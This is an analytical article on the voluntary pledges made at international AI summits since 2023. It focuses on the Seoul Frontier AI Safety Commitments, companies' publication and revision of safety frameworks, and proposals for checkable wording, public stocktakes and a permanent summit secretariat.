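# Proposals to hold signatories to the pledges they make at international AI summits

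## The summit pledges and what happened when they came due

Since 2023, governments have met at international AI summits, where they and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made promises about managing the technology's risks. The promises are voluntary, and a government or company that breaks one faces no penalty. Proposals to hold signatories to their promises include a public review at the next summit and removing companies that break their promises from the official list. Most of the proposals respond to a set of promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 and that came due in February 2025.

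Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second in Seoul. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. No treaty created the series, and it has no secretariat to keep records and follow up between meetings. Each host sets its own agenda, as the changing names suggest.

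In this section, a summit pledge is any voluntary, non-binding promise that a government or company made at an AI summit, and a signatory is whoever agreed to it, whether or not they signed a document. Governments have mostly committed to broad aims in joint declarations. Freshfields, a law firm, listed the parties to the Seoul Declaration as the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China signed at Bletchley before Seoul and in Paris afterwards, but did not join the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Among other things, the parties in Seoul agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are related goals, and it is hard to see how a government could break that agreement.

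The company pledges are more specific. Seoul produced two that are easy to confuse. On 22 May 2024, a group that included Kakao, SK Telecom and Salesforce signed a "Seoul Corporate Pledge" on responsible AI, which Asia Business Daily covered at the time in *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. The pledge relevant here is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Seoul commitments" below), which came out a day earlier. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups it with the governments' declarations as one of the summits' "voluntary outcomes". Both are legally non-binding, but the Seoul commitments, unlike the declarations, contain something that a signatory can visibly fail to do.

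### What the companies agreed to

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) is Chinese. Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. The change log on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an entry for additional organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

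The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable existing systems. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy in a database of AI governance documents, has a preamble, three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. The promise people usually have in mind is in the preamble, where the firms promise to develop frontier AI responsibly and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the time of the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses severe risks, where it sets limits and what it does when a model reaches them.

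Paragraphs I to V fall under the first outcome, that firms effectively identify, assess and manage risks. Under paragraph I, a firm assesses the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, checks whether a model has crossed them, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. The firm picks its own thresholds and may define them by what the model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where it deploys the model. Paragraph III covers mitigations, such as security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run the model). Under IV, the firm says what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and commits, in the document's strongest wording, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"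 if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Under V, it promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The second outcome, that firms are accountable, has a single paragraph, VI. Under it, a firm adheres to paragraphs I–V by, among other things, reviewing its *internal* accountability arrangements and assigning roles and resources, so the firm is accountable to itself.

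The third outcome is transparency. In paragraph VII, firms promise to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Each firm decides what the exception covers. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". A firm's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Of the two governments that negotiated the pledge, South Korea could therefore expect those details from two of the original sixteen firms and Britain from none. In paragraph VIII, firms promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to them, so a firm could comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

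The text contains no reviewer, no reporting form and no penalty. Its only deadline is the Paris summit, and it includes nothing about what happens afterwards. The definitions end with the line "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but don't specify who would assess this. Under the preamble, the firms' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", so long as the firms publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this lets firms revise all eight paragraphs by announcement, including the promise not to build a model that a firm cannot make safe, and leaves only the three one-sentence outcomes fixed.

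People close to the negotiations expected different things from the commitments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the press release that they "ensure" that the leading companies will provide transparency and accountability. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, predicted more modestly that they would speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On that view, journalists, researchers, customers and voters hold companies to account by judging what they publish. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge and added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

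### The record since February 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little to do to meet the pledge, since all three had adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit and the other signatories were partly copying them. On 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened and the pledge fell due, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog nonprofit, published a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" with a letter grade for each of the original sixteen signatories. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six firms got an F. In a press release on 19 February, the group reported that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. It considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better documents, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

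These grades are one small advocacy group's opinion of how good each policy is as written and, where the group had evidence, as carried out. Another grader could penalize vagueness less and give Bs instead of some of the Cs and Ds. The tracker also covers only public information, so a firm would get no credit for details it shared privately with its government under paragraph VII. The finding that a firm published nothing depends much less on the grader's judgment, and there is a second source for it.

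METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. It introduced the idea of such documents in 2023, so it is not a detached observer, but a count leaves little room for bias. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and NVIDIA joined the pledge after the Seoul summit of May 2024, so the list covers twelve of the twenty signatories, or ten of the original sixteen. At least four of the ten firms that the Midas Project found short therefore did have a framework.

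METR's March 2025 edition already listed twelve frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, also counted at least twelve, more than half of them published in 2025. The two sources imply that about seven firms published in the first three months of 2025, around the Paris deadline, and that no others did in the nine months after it. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were inclined to comply to publish. This is not proof, since the EU was drafting a code of practice for the same companies over the same period, but the clustering is hard to explain otherwise.

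METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the other eight signatories as not having published the framework they agreed to publish: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, which METR does not count as a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies might say they have no obligations because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they do not build. The definition of frontier AI is loose enough to make that arguable, but the companies agreed to a text whose only dated promise was to publish a framework.

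Later counts show little change. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to keep their promise to publish a framework. They took the figure from METR, so it is not independent confirmation. The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. Five of the seven had published a framework, but Z.ai and Mistral still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can build in their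 own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework.

All of this concerns whether a firm published something. It is harder to tell whether the firm kept its pledge, and the first step is to check whether the document contains what the firm promised. METR's December 2025 edition tallies common elements in the twelve frameworks. METR did not build the tally from the Seoul text, but most items correspond to one of that text's eight paragraphs.

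| Seoul paragraph | Element in METR's tally | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| III | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| III | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| IV | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
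| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| VI | Accountability arrangements | 12 | none |

A gap in the table is not necessarily a breach, since a firm without capability thresholds may have defined its thresholds another way, as the Seoul text allows. The rows on paragraph IV are more informative, and show that only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four of these six, all except G42 and Microsoft (which it did not assess), had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

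An element's presence is also weak evidence of its quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These criteria are strict for a practice that was about two years old, and nobody in Seoul promised to meet them. Their more relevant finding for the pledge is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

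There is very little public evidence on whether firms do what their frameworks prescribe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says this "often remains unclear". The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but bases this on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. The public record therefore shows clearly who published a framework, less clearly what the frameworks contain, and hardly anything about whether firms follow them.

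### Four parts of accountability

An accountability mechanism needs four parts. The first is a promise worded so that two honest readers with the same facts would agree on whether the signatory kept it. The second is an obligation on the signatory to report those facts to someone outside the firm, in a usable form and on time. The third is a person or body with the recognised job of judging from the report whether the promise was kept. The fourth is a consequence for breaking the promise that the signatory would rather avoid.

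The Seoul text contains one pledge that outsiders can check, which is to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, although who has a frontier model is open to dispute. Most of the other pledges are standards that each firm writes for itself, qualified by "as appropriate" at the points an outsider would want to test. Paragraph VII requires firms to be transparent, but it specifies no form or schedule and includes an exception that firms apply themselves. The text does not provide for anyone to judge compliance or set any consequence for breaking a pledge.

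One could object, following Garfinkel, that the public can judge whether companies keep their pledges, and that those that don't will suffer damage to their reputations. There is some evidence for this. xAI had only a draft framework when the Midas Project marked it down, and it later published a finished one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an interest in saying so. But bad publicity has not so far produced a framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

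Two cases show where the missing parts matter. Mistral's is the simpler one, because the standard was clear and public facts show that the company missed the deadline. But no government has had the task of declaring that it did, and the UK government's page doesn't record it. The page's change log has no entry after 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Someone who reads paragraph IV as a fixed promise will call that a breach, but someone who starts from the preamble can answer that Anthropic changed its approach and published its reasons, as the text allows. Both readings are defensible, and the Seoul commitments give nobody the authority to choose between them.

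## Deadlines and wording that can be checked

People who disagree about whether Anthropic broke paragraph IV mostly agree about what the company did, but not about what it had promised. Any reviewer who took up the case would face the same disagreement. The other proposed remedies can't start without better wording either, though better wording does little by itself. A host who runs a stocktake needs promises to count, a safety institute needs to know what to ask for, and whoever removes a company from the list has to name the promise it broke.

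*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul, as failing on accountability, partly because no outside body can question the companies or impose consequences. But even a body with those powers would need a standard to judge them by, and the Seoul text mostly doesn't supply one.

### What the Seoul text leaves open

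A company that published a safety framework in February 2025 and did nothing more with it would have met the only deadline in the Seoul text. The text sets no date for a first update, for an account of how the company applied its framework, or for the explanation of outsiders' involvement under paragraph VIII.

The pledge also sets no separate deadline for companies that join late. A company that joined three days before the Paris summit had three days to write a framework or, on a generous reading, no deadline. A company that joined now would be promising to publish its framework by the Paris summit, which ended almost two years ago.

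The cluster of frameworks around the Paris summit is weak evidence for deadlines in general because it comes from a single deadline. The undated promises can't be used for comparison because nobody knows when they were due.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs of AGORA's copy. It qualifies companies' commitments to assess risks before and during training, to consider the results of evaluations, including outside ones, to consult their home governments about thresholds, and to give those governments the details they withhold from the public. Paragraph IV has other weak wording. Companies set out processes they "intend to follow", and go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, which leaves that judgment to the company that wants to release the model.

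Deleting these phrases would help, but a bigger gap would remain. Paragraphs I to V mostly require a company to write its own rules and follow them, and the company can rewrite those rules.

### Companies that rewrote their own rules

Anthropic keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, seven of them since the Seoul deadline. Many of the changes are harmless or are improvements. In April 2026 the company reworded a threshold after readers pointed out an ambiguity, and later that month it gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside review of its risk reports.

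Other revisions changed a limit that the company had reached or was close to reaching. The earliest, a minor one, concerned how often Anthropic evaluates its models. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the delay had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That may well be right, but the deadline was precise enough for the company to see that it had missed it, and the company responded by loosening it.

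In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it calls ASL-3, which includes protection against model theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but a revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic called the revision minor. It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month. According to Rost, outside observers described the change as a weakening. Rost points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification.

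The third example is from February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold at a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it required Anthropic to make a written case that it had found and mitigated the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the company no longer commits to writing the case. Anthropic had by then published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, so the public did get much of the relevant information, but the company was no longer obliged to provide such information at the next threshold.

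Version 3.0 also dropped the pause. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because the science of model testing often can't settle whether a model has crossed one. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

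Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, show that the promised pause had been weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the previous version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. Many readers took the promise as binding, and the company did not correct them. Good drafting is supposed to prevent this kind of disagreement. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it in part, because they think being open about constraints is better than making a commitment nobody will follow. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

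Anthropic is probably not unusual, though its case is better documented. ARI writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three of the top developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, doesn't list the instances. But its claim is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

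None of this clearly breaks the Seoul commitments. The preamble allows changes that a company explains in public, and Anthropic explained its changes in more detail than the text requires. A company can therefore loosen its safeguards and still comply fully with the commitments.

### Scoring the White House promises

Outsiders have tried to check similar wording in the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The Seoul preamble repeats the eight almost item for item as a list of "current best practices", from testing by simulated attack to research on societal risks. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had already made these commitments to the White House.

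Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. The commitment on sharing information became four questions, including whether a company belonged to an information-sharing forum and whether it shared non-public information with government. The researchers then searched for what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave it a point on an indicator only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

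OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was about publishing anything. As the authors acknowledge, a company could have kept the others without disclosing it and still scored badly.

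The most important result for drafting is that the two scorers agreed only 75.6% of the time, even though they had already broken the promises into yes-or-no questions and refined the criteria as they went. They name ambiguous wording as a core reason for the disagreements. A summit host judging compliance from the original text would presumably do worse and have companies contesting the results.

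Some of the promises were vague or easy to meet. "Protecting children" had no definition, so Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed by default. The promise to join an information-sharing forum could be checked, but keeping it took almost no effort. All sixteen companies got credit because they belonged to the same government consortium, though only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with government.

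Itemised scoring also lets readers trace mistakes, which they could not do with an overall letter grade. The paper's own average for the security of model weights is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The published scores show that the two figures differ because Palantir gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They want obligations to fit each company's business, as in a 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual imagery, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. They also want companies to report publicly on what they did about each item, for example six months after making the promise. The reports are meant partly to reveal whether companies changed anything because of the promise, which can't be determined from the scores.

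### Paragraph IV, rewritten

Paragraph IV contains the promise people care about most, so it is a good test of how much drafting can achieve. The right-hand column below applies those recommendations to it. The numbers of days are illustrative.

| | Seoul text | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Signatories, for frontier models only | Each company named in an annex, for any general-purpose model more capable than its own previous best |
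| What | Set out the processes it intends to follow at a threshold; do not develop or deploy the model if mitigations cannot keep risks below it | For each threshold in its framework, publish a signed answer on whether the remaining risk is below it. If any answer is no, stop training and do not release the model |
| By when | No date | By the day of release or, for a model in internal use only, within 30 days of first use. Companies that join later start 90 days after joining |
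| Evidence | Not specified | Test results and safeguards behind each answer, plus a list of what the company withheld and which government body received it |
| Failure | Not defined | A missing or late statement, a skipped threshold, or further training or release after a "no" |
| Amendments | Allowed if the company publishes its reasons | Old and new text published 90 days ahead; the old text still governs models already in training |

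The first row is based on the White House commitments. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so most companies could argue that they had none. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under that definition, a Seoul signatory could no longer excuse itself by saying that it doesn't build frontier AI.

The wording in the last row would have made the most difference in 2026. Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment, but the change it announced on 24 February would have taken effect in late May, and any model already in training would have stayed under the old rules. Governments, customers and competitors would have had three months to respond. The drawback is that a company that finds a flaw in its framework would also have to wait to fix it. A sensible draft would therefore let changes that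 tighten the rules apply at once, though people would argue about which changes qualify.

A company that wanted to evade the new text would have plenty of options:

- It could set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them.
- It could test badly and truthfully report that it found nothing. This can happen without bad faith: Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
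- It could release a much stronger model as an update to an old one and deny that it was more capable.
- It could loosen its framework 90 days before starting a training run it expected to be risky.

An outsider could catch a missing or late statement, or a release that contradicts the company's own answer, but couldn't tell a well-founded "yes" from a careless one without access to the model and the people who tested it. The rewrite might even make careless answers more common, since a "no" would now burden the company. Williams and Freund report this problem in Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

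### The case for loose wording

Some people think that making specific commitments is a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post critical of the policy change, thezvi writes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy at Anthropic, holds this view and prefers aspirational goals.

The best argument on this side is that the science of measuring AI risk is still unsettled. Anthropic gives the example of biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If the governments in Seoul had written a test score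 into the text in 2024, companies might now be faithfully reporting scores that are of little use for judging risk.

This is a good reason not to fix thresholds in a summit text, but a much weaker reason not to fix dates. Anyone can check whether a company published a report in March, or gave notice before changing its rules, without resolving any open question in biology. Anthropic's own rewrite fits this distinction. It loosened what the company promised to do about dangerous models, but it also promised a published risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check.

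The other argument for loose texts is that companies sign them more readily. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and work across legal systems. A strict Seoul text might have attracted eight companies instead of sixteen, but the companies were never offered one, so we can't know. Some of the extra signatures added little, though, since several signatories never published a framework. Obligations that differ by company, as in the 2024 White House commitments, could also keep the membership wide without limiting every promise to what the least willing signatory would accept.

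### The Paris Call

The most recent pledge had loose wording and still failed to attract some of the most important developers. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting was not one of the AI summits, but governments and companies made the same kind of promise there. The US Treasury secretary took part, yet the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A stricter text might have lost more signatories, so this doesn't refute the argument that loose wording increases participation.

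The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in full on Government.nl, sets no deadlines. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company with no outside evaluators could arguably keep the promise without changing what it does. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. Stanciuc reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks teeth.

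Two of the promises are easier to check. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists, but it has no deadline and no one in particular is responsible for building it, though one more line could have specified both.

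Even the official copies of the Paris call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy omits it. These may be clerical errors, but anyone checking compliance would first have to establish who signed and what the text was.

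Mistral is on the lists for both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, but in June 2026 it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork for cooperation, but it doesn't mention that some companies missed the deadline or set a new one for them.

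## A public stocktake at each summit

A stocktake is a scheduled public review of what each signatory has done about its earlier pledges. In the simplest version, each summit would open with one, before anyone announced anything new. This would make someone responsible for asking signatories about those pledges. Nobody at these meetings has that job now, which is why Mistral could endorse the Paris Call without first accounting for the framework it promised in Seoul.

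### The proposals of January 2025

Two groups of researchers proposed something like this in the month before the Paris summit. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted governments to make the summits "the definitive global forum" for tracking the Seoul commitments. Companies would update attendees on their safety frameworks, and regular public scrutiny would hold them to their commitments. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI, would also present results, so the review would cover governments as well as companies.

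The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also suggested that locking in the old pledges might matter more than strengthening them, because demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away, particularly with a new administration arriving in Washington. Later summits could take up whatever wasn't yet politically feasible.

Dennis and colleagues asked only that the summit "allow" companies to give updates. Companies with good frameworks would gladly accept, but the others could decline to take part. Somebody has to keep a list of everyone who is supposed to report so that missing reports are noticed.

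The other proposal, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), was a memo from Oxford's Martin School on how to run the summits. Its thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's preparations for Bletchley Park and helped negotiate the Seoul outcomes, and two people who work at Google DeepMind. Four of GovAI's five authors also co-wrote the memo, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent endorsements.

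The memo has three recommendations that bear on a stocktake:

- Hold a smaller meeting of ministers and technical experts between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.
- Keep a small core staff from one summit to the next, working alongside a team that each host appoints.
- Have the previous, current and next hosts plan together as a "troika", with an agenda that covers several years.

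GovAI's proposal would put the stocktake on the summit agenda, and Oxford's would provide people to prepare it. Neither specifies what a company would have to submit or what would happen if it submitted nothing.

Under Velasco and colleagues' timetable, governments would name the next three hosts and begin setting up the secretariat within six months, and adopt joint planning and standard handover procedures within a year. Some of the same authors reviewed progress in July 2026 in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They found that the summits had grown and that the series now had hosts through 2028. But its structures were still informal, hosts still set the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc, which in their view limited the series' effect on policy. They again called for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and extra technical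 meetings.

So governments have competed for the right to host the summits, but the series still lacks what a stocktake would need. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss ministries in charge of communications and foreign affairs, describes a loose form of the troika, an informal arrangement among successive hosts. There is no formal procedure for choosing the next host. In practice the sitting host decides, and the Swiss were still waiting for India's answer a few weeks before the Delhi summit.

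### From the template to the agenda

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, which makes it possible to put illustrative dates on the steps.

Every signatory would fill in the same template. For the Seoul commitments, it could ask whether the company has published a safety framework, when it last changed it, what the old wording was, which models it has released since the last summit and which of its thresholds it tested them against. The template should ask for facts and documents rather than judgments. The two raters who scored the White House commitments often disagreed even though they had no stake in the result, and a company asked whether it had "adequately" assessed a risk would say yes.

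Companies would submit their reports by the end of March, about twelve weeks before the summit. The early date gives others time to read the reports. It also shows which companies did not submit one, the only finding that requires no expertise.

A stocktake needs a compiler to send out the forms, chase late ones, check that the links lead to what the company describes, and put everything into one document. This clerical work can stay separate from judging the quality of the answers. For example, the compiler would record that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with the date and both texts, but would not have to rule on whether that broke paragraph IV.

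*Right of reply.* Each signatory would see its own entry and have two weeks to correct it, since even careful work is likely to contain mistakes. The company's reply should appear unedited next to the entry, because a company could delay publication by negotiating over the wording. Mistral's complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, would appear beside an entry that lists no framework, and readers could see both.

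The document would come out at least four weeks before the summit, late in May, so that journalists and rival companies could examine it. It would need a permanent web address. The official copies of the Paris Call already list different signatories, and a record that moved to a new website with every host would soon have the same problem.

Ministers would hold the stocktake in the summit's first session, with companies present to answer questions. Hosts and companies come for the announcements, so a review on the last afternoon would get less attention than the new declaration.

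Even a well-run stocktake would happen rarely. The Paris summit came nine months after Seoul, but Geneva will come sixteen months after Delhi. Anthropic has revised its safety framework much more often than that, so a company could make a promise, drop it and replace it between two stocktakes. This is the best argument for Oxford's interim meetings. An easier alternative would be to let companies file changes as they make them and review the filings at each summit.

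Outsiders such as METR and the Midas Project already compile much of the information about which companies published what, so an official stocktake would add little to it. But a stocktake would require companies to answer, and it would give the results to ministers, who could question a company in person. It would also give governments an official record, which they still lack, of which companies missed the deadline.

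### When the host loses interest

At present all six steps would go through the host government. A host that disliked the exercise could weaken it without cancelling it, by sending the forms out late, publishing after the summit or moving the session to a side event.

Hosts' interests shift. According to the Swiss ministries' papers, the Paris summit turned from risks to the public benefits of AI and to presenting France as a centre of innovation. The subject of the Seoul commitments nearly disappeared in Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, and that the new company pledges dealt much less with severe risks than the Seoul ones had. A host with those priorities would have had little reason to spend the first morning reviewing who had published a framework for severe risks.

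Some host countries are also home to signatories. France was hosting when Mistral, the best-known French AI company, missed the deadline. The United Arab Emirates, which expects to host in 2028, has two signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and METR lists it among the signatories without a framework, so the Emirati hosts would have to publish a blank entry for one of their own state institutions. Switzerland, like India before it, has no signatory, which makes Geneva one of the easier places to start the stocktakes.

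Sponsorship creates a smaller conflict. The Swiss ministries planned to cover part of the cost with outside money, and gold sponsors, who would contribute at least 250,000 francs, would get a speaker in the official programme. IBM, a Seoul signatory, was among the companies that told the ministries they were interested in taking part or helping. The papers record no payment from IBM. The Swiss government has ruled out any influence by sponsors over the agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Still, it would be better for one office to chase late reports and another to look for sponsors.

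### A secretariat, and what attracts hosts

The obvious fix is a body that outlasts each host's term. Velasco and colleagues compare three versions. In the lightest, the host does nearly everything, with some help from its predecessor and successor, as in the G20. This is cheap and flexible, but records get lost. The heaviest is an independent secretariat with its own staff and budget, which could track commitments with some authority. It would take long negotiations to create, and some governments would distrust it depending on where it was based. For example, the OECD runs secretariats of this kind, but China isn't a member. Velasco and colleagues prefer the version in between, a small permanent unit that works beside the host's team.

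Proponents acknowledge that a fixed programme might discourage the next leader, since presidents and prime ministers have put effort into these summits because they could shape them. International bodies usually begin with a treaty that creates a secretariat, which then organises the meetings. The AI summits would have to develop in the reverse order, and governments would have to be persuaded to give up some of the freedom they now have.

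The Swiss papers show unusually directly what a host wants. In June 2025 the two ministries listed five aims for a summit: to show off Swiss AI, to build bridges between powers, to strengthen Geneva as a diplomatic centre while other cities compete for its institutions, to put AI at the service of international law, and to encourage Swiss businesses to use AI. Following up the pledges of earlier summits was not among them. These aims aren't cynical, since a government has to justify the expense at home, but they support the memo's worry, because a host with such aims would object if someone else took over its programme.

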